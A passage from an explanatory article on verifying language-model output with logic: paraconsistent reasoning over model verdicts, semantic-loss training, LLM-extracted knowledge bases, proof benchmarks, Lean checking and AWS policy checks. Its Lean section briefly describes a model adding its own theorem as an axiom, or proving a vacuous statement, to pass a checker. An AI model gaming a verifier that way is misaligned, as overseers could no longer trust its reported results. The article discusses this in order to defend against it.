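The two answers give one of Belnap and Dunn's four statuses: the model can verify the statement, refute it, do both or do neither. A further value covers replies that answer neither yes nor no, but no model gave such a reply in the experiments.

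To keep a contradiction from spreading, Allen and colleagues record evidence against a statement under a separate predicate, marked with a star. If the rules yield Nonaddictive(valium) and the model refutes it, the program adds Nonaddictive\*(valium), and no rule derives an unrelated statement from these two.

The program reasons with a tableau, a procedure that breaks formulas into parts and explores the possible cases as branches. It closes a branch if a formula receives two incompatible values on that branch. Nonaddictive(valium) and Nonaddictive\*(valium) are different formulas, so the branch stays open and the reasoning can continue.

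### Why the logic stays sound and complete

A proof system is sound if everything it proves from some premises follows from them, whatever truth values the atomic statements have. It is complete if it proves everything that follows from them. Thomas Ferguson, a co-author, proved in 2021 that the tableau system has both properties. The new theorems show that it keeps them when the truth values come from a language model.

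Soundness depends on storing the model's answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different days, but the program always uses the stored pair. The stored answers therefore give each atomic statement a fixed truth value, and the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" determine the truth values of compound statements. An inference that is valid under every assignment of truth values is also valid under this one.

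To prove completeness, Allen and colleagues show that the store could hold any assignment, since somebody could fill it in advance. An inference that is valid for every possible store is therefore valid for every assignment, and by Ferguson's theorem, the tableau proves it.

The theorems don't depend on what the model knows. They would hold even if two coin tosses replaced the model's answers for each statement, as long as the program stored the results. They guarantee that the conclusions follow from the truth values, but the truth values themselves may be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly verifies that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a rule permits pharmacists to recommend safe drugs to pregnant customers. The program then validly derives a dangerous recommendation. Allen and colleagues accept this and compare it to reasoning from any other knowledge base with false facts. Because the program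 stores the answers, a mistake also persists until somebody clears the entry.

The guarantee also assumes that the model interprets the statement as whoever wrote the rules intended. The program passes on the formula unchanged, so the model must rely on the names in it. A model can assess Addictive(valium), but it can neither verify nor refute Addictive(compound7), whatever the compound is.

To measure the quality of the truth values, Allen and colleagues gave six models 800 question-answer pairs, half of them with a wrong answer. The three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.70 on graduate-level science and 0.74 on short factual questions, where 1 is perfect. These scores cover only the cases in which a model gave a definite verdict, which were 59% for the science questions and 58% for the factual ones. In about 30% of cases, a model both verified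 and refuted the same answer.

When asked a single true-or-false question, the same models scored 0.63 and 0.66 over all the cases. The comparison favours the two-question method, which could leave out cases where its answers conflicted. A fairer baseline could also abstain. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current systems would probably score higher.

### The medication-safety test

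Allen and colleagues then built a knowledge base of 228 statements: 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs in 16 classes. They made some of the rules wrong on purpose, such as "benzodiazepines are non-addictive". Working bottom-up, as in Datalog, the program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o to verify and refute each one. Four of the results show how the verdicts came about:

| Derived statement | Model can verify it? | Model can refute it? | Verdict |
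|---|---|---|---|
| Valium is a sedative | yes | no | agreement |
| Valium is non-addictive | no | yes | contradiction |
| Ibuprofen is safe for the heart | no | yes | contradiction |
| Aspirin is safe for the heart | no | no | unsettled |

The aspirin verdict is reasonable, because low doses protect the heart in some patients but carry a risk of bleeding.

The program found 92 contradictions. Twenty-five came from a rule that opioids are non-addictive, 15 from one that antipsychotics have no effect on metabolism, 11 each from rules about benzodiazepines and about beta-blockers for people with asthma, and the remaining 30 from other rules. Each contradiction affected only the drug and property concerned, whereas in classical logic a single contradiction would have affected every statement. Deriving the 712 statements took six milliseconds, while assessing them with 4,272 calls to the model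 took nearly eight minutes.

The test shows that a model can expose wrong rules that are logically consistent with one another, which an ordinary consistency check would miss. However, the errors were obvious and concerned well-known drugs. The 92 contradictions also leave out any wrong conclusions that GPT-4o failed to refute, and such failures are more likely for obscure drugs.

As in the clearance sale example, a contradiction does not cancel the statement. If another rule allowed pharmacists to sell non-addictive drugs without a prescription, the program would derive that they may sell Valium without one. The conflict would appear only in the premises, unless the model also refuted the new conclusion.

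### Training a model towards the rules

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, changes the model itself, whereas the medication test left the model's beliefs unchanged, right or wrong. The training uses a knowledge base of facts and rules and penalises the model for the probability it gives to breaking a rule. The resulting models are called LoCo-LMs.

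The penalty is a semantic loss. To calculate it, the program asks the model about each fact in a rule, for example "Is a daffodil a flower?", and reads off the probability of "yes". It then considers every way of making the facts true or false. For a rule α, the loss is:

L(α) = −log Σ ∏ q

The sum runs over the combinations of truth values that obey the rule, and the product runs over the facts in each combination. For each fact, p is the model's probability of "yes", and q is p if the fact is true in that combination and 1 − p if it is false. The sum is the probability that the rule holds, so the loss is zero only if the model assigns no probability to breaking the rule.

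Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p₁ be the model's probability that it is a flower and p₂ that it is mortal. Three of the four combinations obey the rule, and the sum is:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, the sum is 0.64 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 0.45. If training raises p₂ to 0.95, the sum becomes 0.955 and the loss falls to about 0.05. But training could also reduce the loss by lowering p₁, the probability that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues therefore also use a version that includes the known fact. Only the combination in which both statements are true then remains, so the sum is p₁p₂ and training raises both probabilities.

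The number of combinations doubles with every extra fact. A program avoids listing them all by first compiling each rule into a compact circuit that gives the same sum. This took 2.5 milliseconds per rule, including calculating the loss. The formula treats the model's answers about different facts as independent, which can bias what the model learns.

The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, and facts about animals, plants and objects. Consistency in the table is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfied, counting only rules whose premise the model labeled true. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answers separated true statements from false ones.

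| Method | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| External solver that corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on a limited set of facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Semantic loss with the same facts | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the facts were false, so the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When given 75% of a larger set of facts, ordinary training matched the semantic loss on consistency, at 0.98. The semantic loss therefore helps most when facts are scarce and rules can make up for the shortage.

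Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) on implications and negations together raised its average score across six measures from 0.41 to 0.80. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55 without this training. Training the smaller model on implications alone made its implication scores nearly perfect but lowered its negation score to 0.01, meaning it almost always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation.

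### Unlikely and impossible violations

After the combined training, Llama 2 scored 0.76 for consistency between its own answers on implications, meaning that it still rejected the conclusion in 24% of the cases where it accepted the premise. A lower loss would make such violations rarer, but a language model normally gives every token some probability, so the chance of a violation never reaches zero. If that chance is one in a thousand per question, a service that answers a million questions can expect about a thousand violations.

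A mask or a final check can prevent violations entirely by blocking forbidden output. An external solver comes close to guaranteeing consistency. It changes answers until they agree with one another, but only among the facts in a single call, and the next call may produce a different set. Calanzone and colleagues note that a solver can be added to a trained model. The training then reduces how often the solver has to change answers.

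Both methods depend on correct rules. Calanzone and colleagues hope that a model trained on "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" will also infer that a cockerel can fly, because the two animals are similar. The model could wrongly infer the same about a penguin, which is also similar. In a knowledge base, a rule can include an explicit exception for penguins that people can read and correct, but a generalisation inside a neural network is much harder to find.

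### Where the facts come from

People have traditionally written knowledge bases by hand or extracted them from text by program. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) cites a 2018 estimate that a statement costs $2 to curate by hand and one cent to extract by program. It also indicates how accurate users expect a knowledge base to be. Yago owed part of its success to being more than 95% accurate, and Google did not put its Knowledge Vault into production partly because it fell short of 99%.

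Language models now offer a cheaper source of facts. A program prompts a model for all the facts it can give about one subject, in the form of triples, then does the same for each person, place or thing in the answers, and so on. One series of projects used the American engineer Vannevar Bush as the first subject. According to *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects this way, at a cost of $14,136. About 75% of the triples in a sample were correct.

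Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and obtained 38.4 million triples for $6,992. Human evaluators judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true and 2% false, and could not settle the rest. Part of the improvement comes from the evaluation, because evaluators now saw a description of each subject, which makes clear, for example, whether "Munich" is the city or the 2005 film. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that the share of true statements dropped to 80% when the judge did not see this description.

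Garrido-Merchán and Puente found far higher accuracy on a smaller scale. In samples of 250 facts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct on 99.2% and GPT-4.1 on 99.6%. The topics were famous, such as Plato, Kafka and the First World War, and some of the relations, such as "related to", are hard to get wrong. The figures are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on obscure subjects or precise relations.

Small error rates add up when a program combines facts, and the checker will accept a derivation whether or not its premises are true. If each fact is true with probability 0.945, independently of the others, then five facts used in a derivation will all be true about 75% of the time.

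#### Gaps and duplicates

Extracted knowledge bases are also far from complete. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), with one of the prompts, the reference material supported 71% of the facts GPT-5.4 supplied, but those facts covered only 22% of the reference. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) calls the extracted facts a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because the output depends on the prompt's wording.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that when the triples from GPT-4.1 listed one person as another's spouse, they included the reverse statement in only 16% of cases. When asked for 100 of the missing statements, the model gave the right person 9% of the time. A Datalog program with the rule "if x is the spouse of y, then y is the spouse of x" would add all the missing statements, but it would also copy any mistakes in the originals.

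Wikidata also has gaps. Hu and colleagues could not find 36.8% of their sampled subjects there, but human evaluators used web sources to confirm that 90.5% of the missing subjects they examined exist. With either knowledge base, a closed-world checker would reject many true claims.

Duplicates have the opposite effect and make a count too high. A version that identified things only by their names listed 365 entities as members of the eurozone. After the program merged different names for the same thing, 30 remained. The true number is 21, and the program still counted some governments separately from their countries.

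#### Out-of-date facts

A knowledge base extracted from a model also ends where the model's training data ends, which for GPT-4.1 was June 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found 232 deaths dated 2024 in the triples extracted from GPT-4.1, with a steep fall towards the middle of the year. Nothing in the triples shows that later events are missing, so a checker would still treat someone who died in 2025 as alive. Updating the facts requires a new extraction from a newer model or a separate program that looks for stale entries.

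Hu and colleagues' triples also lack source references, so a reviewer who doubts one has to look for evidence elsewhere. This matters most when the same model produces both the knowledge base and the answers. The checker can then catch an answer that differs from the model's output during extraction, but it will accept a mistake that the model makes every time.

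## Hilbert-style proofs written by language models

A proof in pure logic uses no facts about the world, so it cannot go out of date. Hilbert-style proofs therefore show how well a language model follows exact rules without also testing its factual knowledge.

The usual first exercise is to prove A → A, meaning that a statement implies itself. This is obvious, but it is not an axiom, so it needs a derivation from modus ponens and the two earlier schemas for "if":

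- Schema 1: A → (B → A)
- Schema 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

### Five lines for A → A

The derivation is:

1. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) (Schema 2, with A → A for B and A for C)
2. A → ((A → A) → A) (Schema 1, with A → A for B)
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)
4. A → (A → A) (Schema 1, with A for B)
5. A → A (modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4)

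A checker can verify this proof by comparing symbols, without using the meaning of A. For line 1, it makes the stated replacements in Schema 2 and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. It does the same for lines 2 and 4 with Schema 1. For line 3, it splits line 1 at its main arrow. The left part is identical to line 2, so modus ponens allows the right part, which is line 3. For line 5, it splits line 3 in the same way, finds that the left part is identical to line 4, and accepts the right part, A → A.

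Suppose a model misplaces a bracket in line 2 and writes A → (A → (A → A)). An instance of Schema 1 must have the same formula at its start and end, but this line starts with A and ends with A → A, so the checker rejects it. The miswritten formula is still true whatever A means, and it has a short proof. Even with that proof added, line 3 would fail, because the left part of line 1 would no longer match line 2.

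The checker must be this strict because, if it let a model use (A → A) → B as an axiom, modus ponens with line 5 would give B, which could be any formula.

### The deduction theorem

Most people would instead prove A → A by supposing A, observing that A then holds, and concluding that A implies A. A Hilbert-style system has no rule for suppositions, but the deduction theorem justifies this reasoning. It states that if B is derivable from some assumptions together with A, then A → B is derivable from those assumptions alone. In natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, this step is a basic rule. Many proof assistants use systems based on Gentzen's, according to *Foundations* (2020).

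The proof of the theorem is a recipe for removing an assumption. It puts "A →" in front of every line of the old derivation and adds whatever the new lines need:

- The assumption A becomes A → A, which takes the five lines above.
- An axiom or another assumption S becomes A → S. This takes three lines: S itself, the instance S → (A → S) of Schema 1, and modus ponens.
- If S came from R and R → S by modus ponens, the recipe has already produced A → R and A → (R → S). It adds the instance of Schema 2 that connects them with A → S and applies modus ponens twice, which again takes three lines.

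Removing one assumption therefore roughly triples the length. For example, C follows from A, A → B and B → C in five lines, three for the assumptions and two for modus ponens. Removing A gives a 17-line proof of A → C. Then also removing A → B gives 53 lines, and removing B → C as well gives 161. This last proof needs no assumptions and ends in (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).

The same formula also has a seven-line proof, with two instances of each schema and three uses of modus ponens. But one line replaces all three letters of Schema 2 with compound formulas that are hard to guess from the goal. Whoever writes the proof must either copy long formulas without error or find a trick.

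A library of earlier results also helps. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that starts from the axioms and modus ponens, collects the theorems it derives, and uses them as lemmas in later searches. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems and proofs of human-written problems.

### Training models on generated proofs

Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained models to write proofs in a logic whose only connective is "if", using the two schemas and modus ponens. Hardly any such proofs exist to train on, so they wrote a program that generates them backwards:

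1. The program picks a random formula as the goal.
2. For each formula h that still lacks a justification, it makes a random choice. It may leave h as an assumption, or it may pick a random formula f and justify h by modus ponens from f and f → h, which then need justifications themselves. If h happens to be an instance of a schema, the program can mark it as an axiom.
3. When the proof reaches a set size or depth, the program stops. Any formulas that remain become assumptions.

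The result is always a valid proof when read from the assumptions to the goal. Working forwards would be slower because the program would have to search its earlier lines for pairs that fit modus ponens.

Some formulas of this logic are true under all truth values but cannot be derived from the two schemas. One is Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A. This did not matter here because every problem came with a proof.

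During training, the program also varied the proofs by replacing each letter with a random formula throughout the proof. The proof stays valid, just as a schema covers all its instances. Xia and colleagues call this template transformation and intend it to teach the pattern of a proof instead of its particular symbols.

They trained two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 9,000 proofs of depths 7, 10 and 13. Depth measures how many levels of modus ponens lie between the assumptions and the goal. A checker tested every line of every answer. The share of correct proofs was:

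| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with example proofs in the prompt | 67% | 48% | 26% |
| Either Llama model before training | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 billion parameters, trained | 52% | 30% | 2% |
| 1 billion, with template transformation | 54% | 30% | 4% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| 8 billion, with template transformation | 98% | 66% | 32% |

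The larger model overtook GPT-4o, which is far bigger. Template transformation helped it most at depths 7 and 10. It hardly helped the smaller model at any depth, but it helped both models with problems whose formulas were more deeply nested. Accuracy rose as the share of proofs the program transformed increased to about 70%, then declined, sharply for nested formulas.

The success rate falls with depth much faster than it would if the error rate per level were constant. With a constant error rate, 98% at depth 7 would mean about 96% at depth 13, but the model's rate there was 32%. Part of the reason may be that the number of lines can grow faster than the depth, since modus ponens has two premises and each may need its own proof.

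The problems were also easier than they look, because the generator turns whatever it leaves unproved into an assumption. The model therefore receives the pieces that the proof needs and no irrelevant ones. By contrast, a problem with no assumptions, such as A → A, requires a model to invent the right instances of the schemas.

### A benchmark of 250 problems

Problems not built from a known Hilbert-style proof were much harder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 general-purpose models without training them for the task. Their proof system has Schemas 1 and 2 and a third schema for negation, (¬A → ¬B) → ((¬A → B) → A), where ¬ means "not". The main test has 200 problems, 185 of them with assumptions, and a separate challenge set has 50 longer problems.

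The same models also wrote proofs for 400 problems in a small language for natural deduction, which the prompt explained. Most of the 200 Hilbert-style problems came from the same source and were shorter on average, so any difference in difficulty between the problems themselves should favour the Hilbert-style test. Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the proofs both strictly and after a program had repaired small slips, such as missing brackets. For six of the models, the shares of correct proofs were:

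| Model | Hilbert-style, strict | Hilbert-style, repaired | Natural deduction, strict | Natural deduction, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 39% | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 23% | 67% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 14% | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 14% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 10% | 15% |

The strict columns give the fairer comparison, because the repairs for natural deduction went much further. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the most correct proofs in natural deduction but solved only one in seven of the Hilbert-style problems. It could evidently reason about "if", "and" and "not", but usually could not express that reasoning in three axiom schemas and one rule. On the challenge set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six of the 50 problems, GPT-5.2 three and Gemini 3 Pro one. The other five models solved none. Stronger models have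 appeared since, and they are likely to change these scores before they close the gap between the two proof systems.

When the strongest models misapplied modus ponens, they usually combined A → B with a formula that was not exactly A. The checker detects this error, as it would at lines 3 and 5 of the derivation above. Some models also claimed that a formula was an axiom when it matched no schema, and o3 returned no proof for 102 of the 200 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an incorrect proof of 2,045 lines, although most of the problems that at least one model solved had a proof of fewer than 30 lines.

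#### Do models use the deduction theorem?

A person proving (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) would probably derive C from three assumptions and then remove them by the recipe. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have proposed, but not run, a test of whether models do this. A model would receive each problem twice, once with its assumptions and once with the assumptions moved into the goal. They expect accuracy to drop only moderately on the second version if the model uses the recipe, and sharply if it does not.

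However, a sharp drop would be hard to interpret, because a model that has learned the recipe might still make a copying error somewhere in 161 lines. Counting how many failed proofs begin by following the recipe would help to distinguish copying errors from a failure to learn the recipe.

#### Errors that models can recognise

In another task from the same benchmark, a step may be any logically valid inference, so models do not have to break their reasoning down into schemas. They still made elementary mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, inferred A from "if A then B" and B. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one wrong step from each of 928 faulty proofs by nine leading models and asked the model that had written the proof whether the step's conclusion followed. The models answered correctly every time.

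The models were shown only wrong steps, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored just as well. But they also gave suitable counterexamples, which such a model would not have done. This suggests that many errors come more from losing track during a long proof than from not knowing the rules. Either a program or the model itself can catch such errors by checking each step separately, but only the program can guarantee to catch them all.

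### Allowing only valid next steps

A tool can also check a step before the model writes it. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) describes LogicGuide, which makes it impossible for a model to write an invalid inference in the parts of its answer that the tool controls. LogicGuide masks tokens, as a grammar constraint does, but it gets the list of permitted strings from Peano, a theorem-proving program that can enumerate every statement that follows in one step.

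One of their examples is a puzzle about a mouse that visits a tiger. Whatever visits the tiger also visits the mouse, and whatever visits the mouse is blue. The model works through it as follows:

1. It repeats each sentence and adds a formal version. The mask ensures that the version is well formed.
2. It writes the question as a formal goal.
3. It opens a block for an inference. Peano lists what follows from the recorded statements, and the mask blocks everything else. "The mouse visits the mouse" is on the list, but "the mouse is blue" is not there yet.
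4. The model chooses a statement from the list and repeats it in English. Peano adds the statement to the record, and "the mouse is blue" becomes available.

Outside the blocks, the model writes freely. It also selects which valid step to take, so it may make many correct inferences without reaching the goal.

Poesia and colleagues tested LogicGuide with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, all far weaker than current models. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles like the one about the mouse, LogicGuide raised the two GPT models from chance level to about 80% correct. On 60 new problems about which calendar actions are permissible, obligatory or forbidden, it raised GPT-3 from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7% to 78.3%. LLaMA gained 10 to 20 points on problems with invented or false premises but did worse on ProofWriter, where its formal versions of the puzzles were often inconsistent.

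LogicGuide also reduced the influence of prior beliefs. Models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion sounds plausible, such as "some librarians are healthy people". With the tool, the GPT models scored close to perfect on arguments of this kind, whether or not the conclusions were plausible. However, they sometimes rejected the result. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam was a sheep, but then rejected this because Sam was a snake and stopped trying to solve the problem.

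LogicGuide cannot guarantee that the formal version of a sentence is faithful. In 1.6% of solutions, a model formally derived a wrong answer, mostly because it had left out a "not" when formalizing a sentence. More often, a bad formal version left the model unable to reach an answer. LLaMA, for instance, recorded "sees the cat" as a relation in one place and as a single property in another, so a rule about one did not apply to the other. When no inferences remained, the models declined to answer in 78% of cases, although the prompt had not shown them how to do so, whereas without LogicGuide they nearly always guessed.

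#### Learning from certified steps

Valid steps also make better training material. A model can improve by training on its own solutions that reached the right answer, but on true-or-false questions, bad reasoning reaches the right answer half the time. Without LogicGuide, LLaMA did not improve meaningfully this way. With LogicGuide, training on all solutions with right answers raised its accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round. Training only on those with a complete formal derivation raised it to as much as 86%.

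Some of the benefit carried over to problems that nobody had formalised. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 52.5% on logic questions from admission tests. Its score rose to 58.3% after it was trained on its own correct solutions to puzzles, or to 65% if it had written those solutions with LogicGuide. It did not use LogicGuide during the test.

### Checked proofs in mathematics

LogicGuide depends on a list of valid next steps short enough to enumerate. Most proof assistants, including Lean, instead verify proofs that are already written, and the AI systems that now produce new mathematics use them this way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, from the company Axiom. Its model translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. The system has produced complete proofs for some open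 research problems in about 24 hours.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours of work per textbook page. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, would have taken 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The comparison overstates the saving because it sets hours of human labour against elapsed time on a large computer system, but no team of people could have done the work in a day. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

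In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error.

Before relying on such code, a reader has to confirm that Lean checked the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether the code compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The last condition matters because a model could otherwise add the theorem itself as an axiom and prove it in one line.

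Compiling a formal proof can require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's trusted core has also had a soundness bug, which its developers analysed in a post-mortem in August 2026.

### What the formal statement means

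A proof that passes all these tests establishes the formal statement in the file, but that statement may not be the one its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a model wrote the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n < 3". No number meets it, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. The kernel checks only whether the proof matches the statement, not whether the statement expresses Fermat's theorem.

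A correct statement may also be weaker than the result in the paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. Announcements can also overstate what was proved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof and Lean code narrowed the company's original claim.

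Lean's language reference describes a tool called Comparator for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and proofs from an untrustworthy AI. Someone writes the theorem's statement, without the proof, in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, so that malicious code can do no damage. It then has the kernel or another checker replay the proof, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. This prevents a model's proof of a different statement from being accepted, but it does not help if the trusted statement is wrong.

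The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines and is easy to read. Other theorems have statements that depend on long definitions. Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

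Xena considers the successful proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. A definition that described the wrong group would probably leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. The argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, since a list that covers too much is easier to prove complete.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage. In a shared library, a wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it, and Lean can still accept the proofs of those theorems.

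## Written policies turned into logic

Company rules on refunds or leave usually exist only in ordinary English, unlike a theorem, which a mathematician can state in Lean before a model tries to prove it. A checker therefore needs both the rules and each answer translated into logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does both translations.

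Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues report detailed tests in a later version of the paper. Language models translate the English into logic, and an SMT solver does the reasoning. The solver can handle numbers and other kinds of data as well as true-or-false statements.

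### From a document to rules

The service turns a document into rules in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into passages.
2. A language model looks in each passage for statements that logic can express, and translates them into variables and rules. If a rule is malformed, the program returns the error to the model for repair.
3. The program combines the results. It merges variables whose descriptions have similar embeddings, and renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning.
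4. A person reviews the rules and corrects them. This step is optional.

A 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which is a lot to review by eye, so the service flags contradictory rules and unused variables. It also prints each rule in English from a fixed template, so no language model can add anything to it. The solver generates test cases and works out what the rules imply in each, and the reviewer decides whether the policy implies the same thing.

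The rules contain no "for all" or "there exists", so each check covers a single case, such as one employee. An and colleagues consider this enough because policies written for human readers rarely need anything more complex. The rules may include arithmetic, but complicated arithmetic can make the solver run out of time.

Take a short policy: "Full-time employees may take a leave of absence after more than twelve months' service. Nobody else may." It needs three variables:

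| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| full_time | true or false | Whether the employee works full-time |
| months | whole number | Complete months of service; two years = 24 |
| leave_allowed | true or false | Whether the employee may take a leave of absence |

The models rely on the descriptions to translate questions and answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that a model given a vague description, such as "How long the employee has worked", may not convert two years into 24 months.

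The two sentences of the policy become two rules:

- Rule 1: if full_time and months > 12, then leave_allowed
- Rule 2: if leave_allowed, then full_time and months > 12

Rule 2, which expresses "Nobody else may", is easy to forget. In an example on an AWS help page, *only* full-time employees may take leave. The page's suggested wording, "If an employee is_full_time, then they are allowed", leaves open whether part-time employees may take leave too.

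### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose that an employee tells the company's chatbot that she is full-time, has worked there for 18 months and wants to know whether she can take a leave of absence. The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates this into premises, which describe the situation, and a claim to test:

- Premises: full_time is true, months = 18
- Claim: leave_allowed is true

A solver reports only whether constraints can all hold, so the program has to obtain each verdict from questions of that kind:

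- Can the rules and the premises all hold? If not, the verdict is "impossible".
- Can the rules, the premises and the claim all hold? If not, the verdict is "invalid".
- Can the rules, the premises and the *opposite* of the claim all hold? If not, the verdict is "valid", because the claim must be true whenever the rules and premises are.

If all three combinations can hold, the verdict is "satisfiable", meaning the claim is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it.

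In the example, the rules, premises and claim can all hold. The solver then tries to make leave_allowed false, but Rule 1 requires it to be true for a full-time employee with 18 months' service. The chatbot's answer is therefore valid. If the employee's situation were different, the same answer could receive any of the other verdicts:

| Employee's situation | Can leave_allowed be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict on "yes" |
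|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | yes | no | valid |
| Part-time, 18 months | no | yes | invalid |
| Full-time, length of service not given | yes | yes | satisfiable |
| Both full-time and part-time | no | no | impossible |

Without Rule 2, the answer to the part-time employee would be satisfiable instead of invalid, because nothing in Rule 1 forbids the leave.

The verdicts correspond to Belnap and Dunn's four statuses. The solver uses standard logic, in which a contradiction implies everything, so the program must check the premises for contradictions before it checks the claim. Otherwise it could approve any answer to an employee who gave contradictory information.

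The service cites the rules responsible for a "valid" or "invalid" verdict. For a "satisfiable" verdict, it returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. For the employee who did not give her length of service, the two scenarios might be 18 months and six months, which shows that the chatbot should ask how long she has worked there. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives a similar case, in which an answer confirms that an employee has served long enough for parental leave but does not mention a form that the policy also requires.

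An and colleagues describe a case where such a scenario exposed a mistake that two language models missed. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A chatbot therefore tells a senior with $35.40 that she cannot afford to visit. But visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar. Using credits lowers the discount to 25% and raises the price before tax to $38.13, but $15 of credits cost only $9, so the total falls to $35.34. The service returned "satisfiable" with a scenario that used credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid because they assumed that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal.

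The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is accurate. To catch errors, three language models translate each answer independently, and the solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, the service gives a definite verdict only if all three translations agree, and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous.

A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables capture. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service may judge this claim valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service also only reports its findings and doesn't block answers, so the company's own software controls what is sent to the customer.

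### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues report that the service is 99.4% sound. Soundness here means the measured share of all decisions that are not false approvals, rather than a guarantee.

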